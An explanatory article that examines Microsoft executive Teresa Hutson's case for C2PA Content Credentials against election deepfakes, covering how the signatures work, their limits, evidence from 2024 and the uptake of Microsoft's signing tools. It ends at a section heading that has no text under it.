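# Teresa Hutson's advocacy for content provenance, Content Credentials and the C2PA standard

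## Who Teresa Hutson is and what she argues

Teresa Hutson is a lawyer and Microsoft executive who, in 2023 and 2024, made the company's public case for attaching signed records of origin to campaign and news media. She presented these records as a defense against deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered media that show people saying or doing things they didn't. Provenance is the origin and editing history of a piece of media, or a record of them. Microsoft's records follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body the company co-founded in 2021. The standard is usually called C2PA too. A Content Credential is a record that follows this standard and is attached to a photo, video or audio file. Its digital signature lets people check who issued the record and whether anyone has altered the file since.

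Hutson studied English at Syracuse University and law at Cornell, practiced at the firm Paul Hastings, and then joined Microsoft, where her earlier work was in employment and immigration law. By the time of the 2024 elections she was corporate vice president for Technology for Fundamental Rights. A September 2024 biography by Concordia (2024), which runs an annual policy summit, lists accessibility, connectivity, responsible business practices and the protection of democracy among her team's concerns. All her statements on provenance date from this period. In March 2025 she took over a new Trusted Technology Group, which according to GeekWire combined her old group with the Office of Responsible AI and the company's privacy, safety and regulatory staff.

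She has since moved again, to Corporate Vice President and General Counsel, Technology + Services Group, according to the program of a May 2026 legal conference published by MCCA (2026). An undated biography from NAWL, an association of women lawyers, gives the same title and describes the job as legal support for Microsoft's engineering, sales, marketing and compliance work. Jenny Lay-Flurrie now heads the Trusted Technology Group, according to GeekWire.

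Hutson's public record on provenance consists of only three blog posts and an interview. *Microsoft announces new steps to help protect elections* (Smith and Hutson, November 2023), written with Microsoft's vice chair and president, Brad Smith, sets out most of the case. The other two posts are Hutson's own, and Microsoft lists both on her author page. Microsoft published *Expanding our Content Integrity tools to support global elections* in April 2024 and the other post, which announced an AI-literacy fund with OpenAI (Microsoft, 2024), in May. The interview followed in November 2024. *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (Hutson and Crampton, 2025) reviews a year of the company's work on responsible AI but does not mention provenance.

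### Where the standard came from

Microsoft researchers began working on the provenance of online media in 2019, before Hutson began advocating for it, and built a system called Authentication of Media via Provenance, or AMP. According to Technology Record (2025), publishers using AMP uploaded a manifest, or structured description, of each piece of media they released to a central database. A browser or other application could later search the database and use the manifest to check the item's integrity.

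In February 2021 Microsoft, Adobe, the BBC, the camera-verification company Truepic and others founded C2PA to turn this kind of work into a common standard. Content Credentials kept AMP's manifest, which now logs each edit or conversion and carries a cryptographic signature that makes tampering detectable. According to Technology Record, the coalition grew from a handful of members to more than 250 by spring 2025, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Samsung. C2PA was almost three years old when Smith and Hutson wrote their post, which announced a service that would let political campaigns use its standard.

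### The argument

Smith and Hutson start from four principles. Voters have a right to transparent and authoritative information about elections. Candidates should be able to assert which content comes from their campaign, and should have recourse when someone uses AI to distort their likeness and deceive the public. Campaigns should protect themselves from cyber threats and have access to affordable tools and training. Election authorities should be able to run a secure and resilient process. Content Credentials support the principle about candidates and, less directly, the one about voters.

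Hutson nowhere lays out her reasoning as a list, but her posts support five premises:

1. Generative AI lets almost anyone fake a candidate or a news outlet. The posts assume this more than they argue it. Smith and Hutson warn that authoritarian states may combine AI with traditional techniques of interference, and in April 2024 Hutson offered campaigns and newsrooms tools to "combat the risks of AI-generated content and deepfakes". The plainest statement about ease comes from a colleague, Matt Masterson, who works on elections at Microsoft. In a statement to the US Senate, Masterson observed that deceptive editing no longer takes a background in Photoshop or a computer science degree.

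2. Candidates are entitled to assert what is theirs and to have recourse when someone distorts their likeness. This is the November 2023 principle almost word for word, except that Smith and Hutson use the word "right" only of voters. Of candidates they say "should be able to".

3. A signed record lets them do so. Smith and Hutson write that the credentials allow a person or organization to assert that an image or video came from them, and show whether anyone altered it afterwards. Hutson's April post for Microsoft is firmer: people who see valid credentials "can be certain" that the newsroom, campaign or party released the content.

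4. Voters who can check origin and edits are better able to judge what they see. In November 2023 the means was a pin on the image that a reader clicks to see its history. In April 2024 Hutson described the purpose as helping voters "understand the information they encounter online".

5. Provenance is a necessary part of a defense, though not the whole of one. Hutson's April post for Microsoft concedes that Content Credentials "alone are not a panacea" for deepfakes and goes on to call them a critical component of a defense strategy for trusted media.

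A signature helps candidates identify content as their own. It gives them no recourse against a stranger who makes a fake, because they never handle the stranger's file. Smith and Hutson look for that recourse in legislation. In the same post, they endorse the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a bipartisan Senate bill that would prohibit using AI to make materially deceptive depictions of federal candidates in political ads, with exceptions for parody, satire and newsrooms.

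Neither the November nor the April post cites any evidence for the premise about voters' judgment, which is an empirical claim. Voters first have to encounter the credentials and know what they are. Microsoft's May 2024 post says that part of the fund's money went to a C2PA campaign explaining, among other things, how people "should anticipate eventually engaging with these indicators". The word "eventually" suggests that many of the two billion people due to vote that year might not encounter the credentials before voting.

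### Marking the real instead of catching the fake

Detection and labeling are other ways to fight deepfakes. Detection means examining a suspect file, by software or by eye, for signs of manipulation, and it has to keep up with every improvement in the generators. Labeling requires the maker of the AI tool or the platform showing the file to attach a notice to synthetic media, so it depends on cooperation that a hostile state will not give. Marking authentic media gives the work to the honest party, who has a motive to do it and holds the original file.

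Hutson does not make this comparison explicitly in her posts. She emphasizes the control the tools give an organization, which can use them to "send a signal" that content is verifiably its own without anyone else having caught the forgery. The division is not perfectly clean, since a Content Credential can also record that AI generated an image, which is a kind of label. Smith and Hutson blur it further when they describe the credentials as "digital watermarking". A watermark is embedded in the picture or sound itself, whereas a Content Credential is data attached to the file, so stripping off that data removes the credential but not a watermark.

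Her colleagues have given different accounts of what a voter should do with the mark. Masterson wanted campaigns to claim what is authentic, "thereby enabling consumers to reject that which is not". That rule works only if nearly all genuine media carries a mark. In 2024 most of it did not, so a voter who followed the rule would have rejected a great deal of genuine material along with the fakes. Andrew Jenks, who works on provenance at Microsoft, described a more modest aim in a feature the company published. He wanted to give people context for their own decisions, not tell them which content is trustworthy. Hutson is closer to Jenks in her April post, where she explains what a valid credential establishes but not what anyone should infer from a missing one.

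### Did deepfakes deceive voters in 2024?

In November 2024, after the US election, Hutson gave an interview at the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. Microsoft was a partner in the production, so the setting was friendly. According to GZERO Media's *Rebuilding post-election trust in the age of AI*, she said that deepfakes had not significantly altered electoral outcomes but had a subtler effect: "people are less confident in what they're seeing online."

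Microsoft's own analysts had been making the first part of this argument since spring. Microsoft Threat Analysis Center's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024) appeared on April 17, five days before Hutson's post on the expanded tools. The analysts had logged cases of Russian, Iranian and Chinese actors using generative AI. They concluded that the hypothesis of mass deception by high-production deepfake video "has not borne out", a finding Hutson's post does not mention. Such content rarely spread widely, and it fooled audiences in only a few cases. Fake news stories bearing a real outlet's logo, a trick at least a decade old, drew several times more views and shares than any fully synthetic video the team had assessed.

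The same analysts said that a little AI-generated audio laid over authentic video convinced more people than a wholly invented clip. They also said audio worked better than video, citing the fake recording of the politician Michal Šimečka and the journalist Monika Tódová that circulated during Slovakia's election campaign. By their account, fakes did better in phone calls and direct messages, where nobody else is around to object, during breaking news, and when they impersonated little-known people such as local election workers. Clint Watts, who ran the center, told a conference that September that audiences had been "remarkably brilliant" at spotting deepfakes in crowds, but that people tend to fall for them when alone, The Washington Times (2024) reported.

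Little had changed by August. Microsoft Threat Analysis Center's *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024) identified one Russian and one Chinese actor using generative AI with "limited to no impact". Nearly all the observed groups had tried AI content, but many had gone back to simple edits, miscaptioned material and false stories carrying trusted logos.

Microsoft sells AI products and has an interest in AI's risk to elections being judged small, so outside assessments matter here. US intelligence agencies reached much the same view in ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024), judging that generative AI was improving and speeding up parts of foreign influence operations but had not revolutionized them. In October the Atlantic Council (2024), a Washington think tank, compared the risk to "a cancer" more than "a heart attack",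 with more disinformation in the short term and deeper mistrust later. Both assessments appeared before the US vote. In December the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 uses of AI in that year's elections worldwide, collected by the magazine WIRED. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024) they found no deceptive intent in half of them, and judged that the deceptive ones would have cost little to make without AI.

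Issue One, a political reform group, disagrees in *Flood the Gap*, arguing that fears of a "post-truth election" came true "in many ways". Its main complaint is that foreign governments exploited social divisions and platforms let them, and it agrees that the voting itself had few disruptions. This is compatible with what Microsoft's analysts reported.

So the first premise is true of what the technology can do, but it was a poor guide to what misled people in 2024. This partly supports the case for provenance, because the forgeries that spread best borrowed the names of news organizations, and readers can check such a story if the newsroom signs its work, whether or not AI was involved. But provenance is less useful against a faked voice on the telephone, because the listener has nothing to click, and a local election worker is unlikely to have much signed media for comparison.

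These findings have also aged. In April 2024 the analysts warned that any sophisticated election deepfake would probably be made with a tool that was not yet on the market. Watts's confidence in crowds rested on people noticing that a fake "isn't quite right". By June 2026, *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) described AI-generated images as all but impossible to tell from genuine ones. A premise that was weak in 2024 may be considerably stronger now.

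### From deceived voters to doubting voters

According to GZERO Media's summary, Hutson calls the general loss of confidence the "liar's dividend". The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, who coined the phrase, meant something narrower. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), they argued that as the public learns how convincing fakes can be, a person caught on a genuine recording can more easily dismiss it as fake. The dividend is the advantage that person gains, which widespread doubt makes possible but does not guarantee.

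Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the narrower claim in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). In five survey experiments, they showed more than 15,000 American adults real scandals involving politicians, followed by hypothetical responses from the politician. Falsely claiming that the story was misinformation won back more support than apologizing or staying silent, and it did so across party lines. The tactic worked when people had read about the scandal but largely failed when they had seen it on video. The false claims did not lower people's general trust in the media.

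That result is awkward for an advocate of Content Credentials, which attach to pictures, video and sound. In the experiments, the dividend was large when there was no recording to sign and small when there was one. But video may have lost some of its authority since then. If voters come to treat footage as they treated text, a way to prove that a recording is genuine would be much more useful.

The evidence for the wider doubt Hutson described is weaker than her confidence suggests. The Atlantic Council forecast mistrust but did not measure it. A March 2026 survey cited in Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge* (2026) found that 85 percent of US adults believed AI-generated content would spread false information about that year's midterms. This shows that people expect to encounter fakes, but not whether they have stopped believing genuine material.

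If Hutson is right about the doubt, though, her case is stronger because it no longer depends on deepfakes having swung an election. Provenance also has a natural purpose, since a voter who doubts everything could use positive proof that something is real. Detection helps that voter less, because failing to find signs of forgery does not prove there was none.

The recordings that politicians want to disown tend to come from bystanders, leakers and opponents, and no campaign will sign a clip that damages it. Campaign credentials therefore protect material that hardly anyone disputes. A news photographer who signs an image when taking it is much better placed to rebut a false denial. Concern about voters doubting real recordings, rather than being deceived by fake ones, therefore strengthens the case for newsrooms to use credentials but does little for the case for campaigns. Masterson's version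 of the argument also risks giving politicians a new excuse, because if voters learn to reject whatever lacks a mark, a politician caught by an unsigned phone video can cite the missing mark to dismiss it.

In Paris, Hutson also raised the problem of sexual deepfakes of women in public life, which she feared could deter women from seeking leadership roles. Proof of origin does very little for these victims. The images humiliate and intimidate even when every viewer knows they are fake, and a woman has no original she could sign to rebut them. She needs the images taken down and their makers held to account, which belongs to the "recourse" half of the November 2023 principle. The bill that Smith and Hutson endorsed there would not cover most of these cases either, because they describe it as dealing with deceptive depictions of federal candidates in political ads.

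## How a Content Credential works and what it proves

A campaign that photographs its own rally has an original to sign, unlike the target of a sexual deepfake. Hutson's third premise is that signing lets the campaign claim the picture as its own. The cryptography is standard and much of it is decades old, so the premise depends mostly on what the signature covers and whose name is on it.

### Signing the photograph

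Under the technical specification from C2PA (2026), the camera or editing program first assembles statements about the photograph, called assertions, which might include the camera model, the time and a small preview image. Every manifest needs two assertions, according to an explainer from C2PA (2025). One records actions such as "created" or "edited", and the other holds a hash that ties the manifest to this particular file.

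A hash is a short value computed from a file. SHA-256, one of three hash functions that C2PA allows, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. The same file always gives the same bits, and any change to the file changes them.

The program then writes a claim, which lists the assertions with a hash of each. It signs the claim with the campaign's private key, a secret number, and includes a signing certificate, in which an issuer vouches that the matching public key belongs to a named organization, product or device. The assertions, claim and signature form the manifest, which the program embeds in the image file.

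In symbols, let $x$ be the picture data, $H$ the hash function and $k$ the private key. The program computes $h = H(x)$ and puts $h$ among the assertions $A$. Treating the list of hashes in the claim as a single hash, it then computes the claim $c$ and the signature $s$:

$$c = H(A), \qquad s = \mathrm{Sign}_k(c)$$

The program can also request a time-stamp from an independent authority to show that the signature existed by a certain date. Without one, the manifest stops validating when the certificate expires. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis led from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, describes an image from the Arizona Secretary of State's C2PA pilot. It validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22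 months.

### The three checks

When a voter opens the photograph in a checking tool, the tool first looks for a signed manifest. If there is none, the photograph's origin remains unresolved, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out.

Next, the tool uses the public key in the certificate to test $s$ against $c$, and checks whether the certificate traces back to an issuer on its trust list. C2PA calls a manifest "Valid" if the signature passes and the certificate was in date, but "Trusted" only if the tool also accepts the issuer. Anyone can issue themselves a certificate under any name, so a voter who wants to know who signed needs a "Trusted" result.

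Finally, the tool computes the hash of the picture and compares it with $h$. Suppose someone has darkened one pixel of the banner behind the candidate, turning $x$ into $x'$. Then $H(x') \neq h$, and the check fails. The odds of an accidental match are about 1 in $2^{256}$. If a forger replaces $h$ with $H(x')$ in the manifest, $A$ changes and $H(A)$ no longer equals $c$. Changing $c$ to match invalidates the signature, and making a new one requires $k$. The forger could sign with another key, but the tool would then show a different certificate.

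This check requires an exact match, but it doesn't show what changed. Nemecek, He and colleagues note in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) that recompressing or converting an image breaks the match even when the picture looks the same. The check therefore fails in the same way whether a platform compresses the rally photograph or a forger swaps the candidate's face.

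The hash also leaves out some of the file. It has to skip the manifest because the manifest contains the hash, and C2PA lets signers exclude other parts so that people can later remove private details such as location. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the GPS location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a checking tool on C2PA's approved list displayed the false location without a warning. The hash still protected the pixels, but the location of an event such as a rally can matter as much as its appearance.

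### Recording an edit

Campaigns seldom publish a photograph exactly as it left the camera. Suppose a staff member crops it in a program that supports the standard. The program checks the original manifest, $M_1$, and records the result. It keeps $M_1$ in the file and adds a second manifest for the cropped picture, $x_2$. Leaving out the claim, the new entry is:

$$M_2 = \{\text{"cropped"},\; H(x_2),\; H(M_1)\} + \text{a new signature}$$

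Because $M_2$ contains a hash of $M_1$, nobody can substitute a different history without invalidating the newer record. A voter can see who signed the original and who signed the crop.

The tool compares the picture only with the newest hash, since the original pixels are no longer there to test. It can confirm that $x_2$ is what the editing program signed, but not that cropping was the only change. The voter has to rely on the program's record of its edits for that.

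### Why a credential is not a watermark

Smith and Hutson describe the credentials as both watermarking and a set of metadata in the same sentence. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a study by a Microsoft team that included Andrew Jenks, treats provenance metadata, watermarks and fingerprints as three separate methods. It divides watermarks into those people can perceive and those they can't.

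| | Where it is stored | What it can carry | What it survives | Result of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Attached to the file, or in a separate store | A detailed history, previews and a certificate | Copying of the intact file, but often not screenshots or conversion | Exact |
| Imperceptible watermark | In the picture or sound | A short code, often an ID that leads to a fuller record | Most compression and conversion, but not skilled removal | Probabilistic |
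| Visible mark | On the picture | A logo or a few words | Copying and screenshots, until someone crops or paints it out | A viewer's judgment |
| Fingerprint | In a database | Nothing itself, though it can lead to a stored record | Small edits | Probabilistic |

Detection of the watermark that Nemecek and colleagues tested is probabilistic. The watermark hides 256 bits in an image, and the detector reports a watermark if it recovers at least about 75 percent of them correctly. In an unmarked image, about 50 percent should match by chance. If the bits behave like coin tosses, the standard deviation is $0.5/\sqrt{256}$, or about 3 percentage points. The threshold is then eight standard deviations above chance, so false alarms should be extremely rare. But the detector will miss a marked image that is damaged enough to score below the threshold.

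Fingerprints are also inexact, because the soft hashes behind them are meant to stay similar when a picture changes slightly. Two different pictures can produce the same fingerprint. C2PA therefore recommends that a person review any credential a tool finds by matching fingerprints.

The confusion matters to a campaign because the two technologies fail in opposite ways. Smith and Hutson write that credentials travel with the content, "creating a permanent record and context wherever it's published". That overstates the permanence of metadata, which a screenshot doesn't copy. A campaign that took the claim literally might expect its name to appear on every copy of the rally photograph and call a supporter's screenshot suspicious because it has no credential.

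A campaign that did use a watermark could make the reverse mistake. Engineers design robust watermarks to survive editing, so the mark would probably remain after someone changed the words on the banner. It could link the picture to the campaign but not show that the picture was unaltered, which is half of what Smith and Hutson promise. Some systems use a watermark to find a lost manifest.

### What a valid credential establishes

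Four claims about the rally photograph are easy to run together:

1. This organization signed the file.
2. The file is unchanged since signing.
3. The statements in the manifest are accurate.
4. What the picture suggests is true.

If the trust list is sound and nobody has stolen the signing key, a valid credential establishes the first two, except for any data the hash leaves out. It does not establish the third. C2PA says it does not judge whether provenance data is "true", and offers only to show that the data is well formed, has not been tampered with and comes from a recognized signer. A hash is even less able to test the fourth. Young and colleagues write that validated provenance does not prove that content is true, and that trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer.

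Some statements in a manifest are more reliable than others. A time that a secure camera records automatically is better evidence than a place name that a press officer types in. C2PA therefore divides these statements, which it calls assertions, into two lists. It attributes assertions on the "created" list to the signer. Assertions that a person enters belong on the "gathered" list, where the signature protects them from later changes but the signer doesn't vouch for them.

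### Can viewers be certain?

Hutson made a version of the first claim when she wrote for Microsoft that viewers "can be certain" who released the content. Two difficult cases show its limits.

In the first case, the campaign signs a genuine photograph of a crowded rally. Months later, an opponent reposts the intact file with a false caption saying that the crowd had just attacked a reporter. All three checks pass because the caption is in the post, not the file. Viewers would know that the campaign released the picture but be wrong about what it showed. The credential might even make the caption more convincing by attaching the campaign's name to the photograph.

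The campaign itself could also mislead people by presenting an old photo of a crowd as last night's. If it had signed the picture when it was taken, anyone who checked the time-stamp could see that the picture was old. But Golaszewski and colleagues found that an attacker can replace a time-stamp without a checking tool detecting the change.

In the second case, the campaign generates a crowd with AI and signs the image. An honest signer would record in the manifest how the image was made, but C2PA doesn't require this, and the signature is valid without it. Nemecek and colleagues demonstrated this by taking AI images with a watermark that identified them as synthetic and signing them with manifests that did not mention AI. The signatures passed verification, and the detector still found the watermark. The researchers had issued their own certificates, so a tool that followed C2PA's trust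 list would not have graded these manifests "Trusted", but it would have if a listed signer had left out the same fact.

Their proposed remedy is to read the two results together and flag any contradiction. This method sorted all 3,500 of their test images correctly, but it can help only if the AI generator added a watermark that the tool can read.

Hutson's sentence is true in both cases because it is about who released the content, not whether the content is truthful. She goes further in her next sentence, saying people can tell from the editing history whether the media "has been altered in any way." The hash does reveal later changes to the picture, but the history is the signer's account, which is the third claim. She limits her statement to changes made after the organization added its credentials, so she promises nothing about earlier edits.

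Even the first claim is not certain, because a signature shows that someone used the key, not that the campaign released the picture. If a volunteer's phone signs photographs as it takes them, a leaked one will pass every check although the campaign never published it. Someone outside the campaign could also get hold of a key. The issuer can then revoke the certificate, but C2PA does not require checking tools to look for revocations. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image signed with a certificate that Nikon later revoked. One approved tool reported the signature as valid and another as invalid, and neither reported the revocation.

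They conclude that C2PA fails to meet its own security goals and that nobody should yet rely on it for journalism or legal evidence. Their examples mostly concern revocation, timestamps and excluded data, and they accept that the underlying cryptography is well tested. So the basic promise to campaigns still holds, but it depends on conditions that an ordinary voter can't check.

### Whose name is on the signature?

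A more basic difficulty with the word "campaign" is that the standard stopped counting people and organizations as "actors" in January 2024, three months before Hutson's post. The change came with version 2.0 of the C2PA specification, which also introduced a default trust list for certificates issued to hardware and software. A tool that uses only this list can show a voter that a recognized camera or editing program signed the rally photograph, but not that the campaign did.

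A campaign can still be identified by name in two ways. First, checking tools may accept other trust lists, so a tool could recognize the campaign's own certificate. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, keeps such a list for verified news publishers. Second, the campaign can add its own signature. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* describes how a named person or organization signs selected statements in the manifest, separately from the software's signature. How much that proves depends on how well someone checked the signer's identity. C2PA no longer defines how such an assertion should express identity, so the assertion's security depends on the outside standard the campaign chooses.

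Premise 3 therefore holds if the credential names the campaign and the voter's tool recognizes that name. Smith and Hutson's word "assert" describes this better than Hutson's "certain". Governments have since adopted the same premise. In October 2026, Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced a UK trial to help people spot "trusted government content". A credential could show that a picture came from the government, but people would still have to decide whether to trust its message.

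### The Conformance Program and security levels

All of this depends on the trust list. C2PA describes the version in use when Hutson wrote as internally maintained and unofficial. In 2025 it moved the list into a new Conformance Program, which covers the products that create credentials, the tools that check them and the authorities that issue certificates. Applicants sign a legal agreement and supply evidence about their product, including how it generates and stores keys, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. C2PA publishes a list of the products it accepts.

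This gives voters a better reason to believe a certificate than an unofficial list did, but the vetting has limits. According to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), participants in the first phase declared their own compliance because audits were complicated and C2PA wanted to launch quickly. A year later, Golaszewski and colleagues found that approval still relied largely on self-reporting and did not involve examining a product's source code. That may help explain why approved tools can disagree about the same image.

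The program has two security levels, also called assurance levels. A higher level means more confidence that the product behaved as intended when it signed and that nobody had tampered with it. The issuer writes the level into the signing certificate, and one copy of a product can receive a lower level than its design allows. The Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the higher level, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. Golaszewski and colleagues altered GPS data from the same phone line, so even the higher level does not mean that the signature protects everything in the file. The level also does not show whether the campaign using the phone is honest. It mainly supports the first two claims, along with any statements the device makes automatically.

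The program had both security levels when it launched in 2025, although Young and colleagues link them to version 2.3 of the specification, dated January 2026. Version 2.3 added support for live video and plain text, and C2PA's list of changes for it does not mention the levels. Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. A voter can benefit from the security level only if the checking tool displays it in a way the voter can understand, and in January 2026 Young and colleagues were still urging toolmakers to explore how to do that.

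## The tools offered to campaigns and newsrooms

Microsoft first announced its signing service in November 2023 under the name "Content Credentials as a Service". Smith and Hutson wrote that it would open in the spring as a private preview, offered first to political campaigns. Insurance Journal (2023), citing an unnamed source, reported that candidates would get the tool for free and that other groups might get it after the 2024 US elections.

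In April 2024 Microsoft extended the preview, already open to US campaigns, to parties and campaigns in the EU and to news organizations worldwide. The company now called the service its Content Integrity tools and promised to provide them free through 2024. To join, parties applied to Microsoft's Campaign Success Team and newsrooms filled in an online form.

The tools grew out of a prototype for authenticating photographs of war damage in Ukraine. After the 2022 invasion, local photographers were recording damage to cultural sites, partly as evidence for restitution, but faked war images made people doubt the genuine ones. *Fighting deepfakes with more transparency about AI*, Ho's October 2024 feature for Microsoft, describes how the photographers used the prototype to show that their pictures were real.

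### Signing, capturing and checking

A campaign can use Content Integrity Certify, a private web application, to add a Content Credential to a finished photograph of a rally, and then publish the signed copy. A newspaper can do the same with a picture from its own photographer.

For new recordings, staff can use Content Integrity Capture, a phone application that Microsoft developed with Truepic. They use it instead of the phone's ordinary camera to record photographs, video and audio. Truepic says its software verifies the device and the data and embeds the credential when the recording is made, so there is no separate signing step.

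Content Integrity Check, the tool for everyone else, is a public website where a voter or fact-checker can test a file for credentials and read what they contain. By October 2024 Microsoft also had a browser extension that did this. Unless the platform displays the credential, a voter who wonders about the rally photograph has to check it on the website or install the extension. That is more work than clicking a pin on the image, which is how Smith and Hutson had described the process.

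### Why it matters when the signing happens

Certify and Capture both attach Content Credentials, but Capture, the phone application, lets a campaign prove more. If a staff member copies part of the crowd in a photo to make a rally look twice as big and then signs the photo in Certify, the credential will be valid but will not show the edit. The history in the credential begins only when the organization adds it.

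With Capture, the history begins when the phone records the picture. The staff member cannot paste in extra people first, and adding them later breaks the match with the hash. If the phone and application are secure, the record therefore supports the stronger claim that the picture shows what the camera recorded. The Ukrainian photographers needed to prove this. Truepic also gives the liar's dividend as a reason for signing at capture.

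A camera records a staged event as accurately as a real one. In his written testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, *Securing US elections from nation-state adversaries*, Smith (2024) described several staged videos from a Russia-affiliated group that Microsoft tracks as Storm-1516. In one, actors posing as Ukrainian soldiers burned an effigy of Donald Trump. In another, which received at least five million impressions, actors posing as supporters of Kamala Harris assaulted a supposed Trump supporter. If someone had filmed these scenes with a capture application that attaches Content Credentials, the credentials would have been valid but would not have shown that the scenes were staged.

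Capture also suits only some of what a campaign publishes. A typical ad combines many clips with music, captions and a voice-over. To keep the stronger record, the campaign would have to capture every clip this way and edit them in software that preserves their manifests. Otherwise it can only sign the finished ad, which leaves all the weaknesses shown by the doctored rally photograph.

### What was running in 2024

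Hutson also signed Microsoft's reply to Senator Mark Warner, who had asked how the company was dealing with deceptive AI in elections. The undated letter refers to the April announcement as "last month", which places it in May 2024. Because it is a company's answer to a list of questions, it is better evidence of what Microsoft was doing than of what Hutson thought.

According to the letter, Microsoft was adding Content Credentials to all images from Bing Image Creator, Designer and Copilot, and from the image generators it offered businesses through Azure OpenAI. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, had begun labeling images and videos that carried credentials, starting with its main feed. Election authorities could use the signing tools on the same terms as parties. Microsoft staff had briefed political organizations in Europe, India, South Africa, Mexico and the United States on how deceptive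 AI might be used against them and on what the tools could do.

The company had also opened a reporting portal for candidates who found deepfakes of themselves on its services. Anyone could use it to report AI-made falsehoods about how, when or where to vote. The portal comes closest of anything in the letter to the "recourse" that Smith and Hutson said candidates should have. But it covered only Microsoft's own consumer services, such as LinkedIn and Xbox, so candidates could not use it to report deepfakes on Facebook or X.

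### The accord, the fund and the bill

Warner's questions followed up on the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections, a voluntary agreement that technology companies announced at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. The accord covers AI-generated audio, video and images that deceptively fake candidates or election officials, or that give voters false information about voting. Smith told the Senate that the accord contained eight commitments. It included few ways to tell whether a company had met them, and Just Security, a law and policy site, criticized its "overall lack of concrete benchmarks for progress".

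In May, Microsoft and OpenAI followed with the $2 million Societal Resilience Fund, equal to a tenth of a cent for each of that year's two billion potential voters. Microsoft named four organizations in its announcement, including a training program for older Americans and an institute that works with election authorities. C2PA's educational campaign would explain, among other things, how provenance and watermarking complement each other. Microsoft did not give C2PA's share of the fund in the announcement.

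Congress did not pass the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act before the 2024 election. Campaigns & Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms* reports that OpenAI's plan for 2026 included support for legislation on the use of AI in elections.

### How many organizations used the tools?

Microsoft appears never to have published a figure for how many organizations used the tools. The closest it came was Ho's feature, published a month before the US election, which says that "several political, elections and media organizations" were using them. Warner had asked specifically about Microsoft's work with candidates and election officials on using credentials in their public communications. The reply Hutson signed describes briefings and offers of free access but does not say whether any campaign had attached credentials to its content.

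Smith's account of the signing pilot contains no numbers, though Microsoft gave figures for other activities. In the letter, it expected its briefings to reach nearly a thousand participants by the US election. By September, Smith reported more than 4,700 participants at over 150 training sessions in 23 countries. He also testified that awareness campaigns outside the United States had reached more than 350 million people and produced almost three million "engagements", or fewer than one for every hundred people reached. Microsoft would probably have mentioned a large number of signers, given how carefully it counted its training sessions, but the omission does not prove that the number was small.

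A third-party listing for Microsoft's phone application, *Content Integrity Capture*, shows more than 5,000 downloads from Google Play and 38 ratings in total, averaging 3.0 out of 5 on Google Play and 2.1 on Apple's App Store. Downloads are a poor measure of uptake, because anyone could install the application but only participants in the pilot could use it. The latest update on the listing "added EU region support" on August 28, 2024, after the European Parliament election in June. The note gives no details of what was missing before then, but European parties may not have had the full application in time for that election, which Microsoft had cited when it invited them.

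Some campaign material carried credentials in 2024 with Adobe's help. In *Progress by company*, the AI Elections Accord's collection of signatories' own reports, Adobe describes working with the US party conventions to add verifiable attribution to official campaign materials. Nota, which makes AI software for publishers, reported signing up dozens of television stations, newspapers and radio stations to a system that follows the C2PA standard. That system labels media made with AI, which is different from a newsroom signing its own photographs.

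Nobody seems to have published an independent evaluation of Microsoft's tools. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) assessed the accord as a whole and concluded that voluntary commitments are "no substitute for enforceable regulations and external oversight". It can't show how well the signing pilot worked because it relied on what the companies reported. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that the researchers accepted those claims as truthful and did not check them against outside information. So there is no public evidence on whether voters looked at a campaign's credentials or whether doing so helped them judge what they saw.

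### After the 2024 elections

Microsoft promised free access only through 2024, and it appears to have announced neither an end to the preview nor a renewal. The tools became less prominent, however. Microsoft's *Canada is Heading into a Federal Election* (2025) repeats the principle that candidates should be able to assert which content is theirs. It offers Canadian parties email security, a version of Microsoft 365 for campaigns, training and a support line, but no way to sign their content. It mentions provenance once, as an area of innovation that the company supports.

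Early in 2026 Dave Leichtman, Microsoft's senior director of global elections, gave a long interview to a British election-observation group's podcast (Observations, *Tech and Democracy*). When asked about the full scale of the company's election work, he talked about cybersecurity, accurate voting information and blocking its image generators from depicting candidates during election periods, but did not mention the signing tools. He was the only member of a team of about seven who worked solely on elections. He said the fear that deepfakes would destroy democracy in 2024 "just didn't pan out", which may help explain why a tool built in response to that fear lost its place in the company's election work.

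Microsoft had also changed its message to voters by the midterms. Its "Check. Recheck. Vote." campaign began in 2024 as a warning about deepfakes and encouraged people to look for signs of provenance. In September 2026 Microsoft (2026) described a new version, which advised voters to use AI chatbots and search summaries carefully and to check the sources behind an answer. The next day the company published its main post on the midterms, *2026 midterm elections: Helping voters navigate election information in the age of AI*, by Ginny Badanes, who runs its Tech for Society group.

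The accord had also lapsed. In June 2026, Verified Voting's *Open Letter re AI Elections* called on technology companies to adopt content provenance and labeling and to commit to the accord for future elections. By October, senior Democrats in Congress were accusing the companies of "backsliding" on election security (DiMolfetta, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms*, 2026).

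### When the campaign makes the fake
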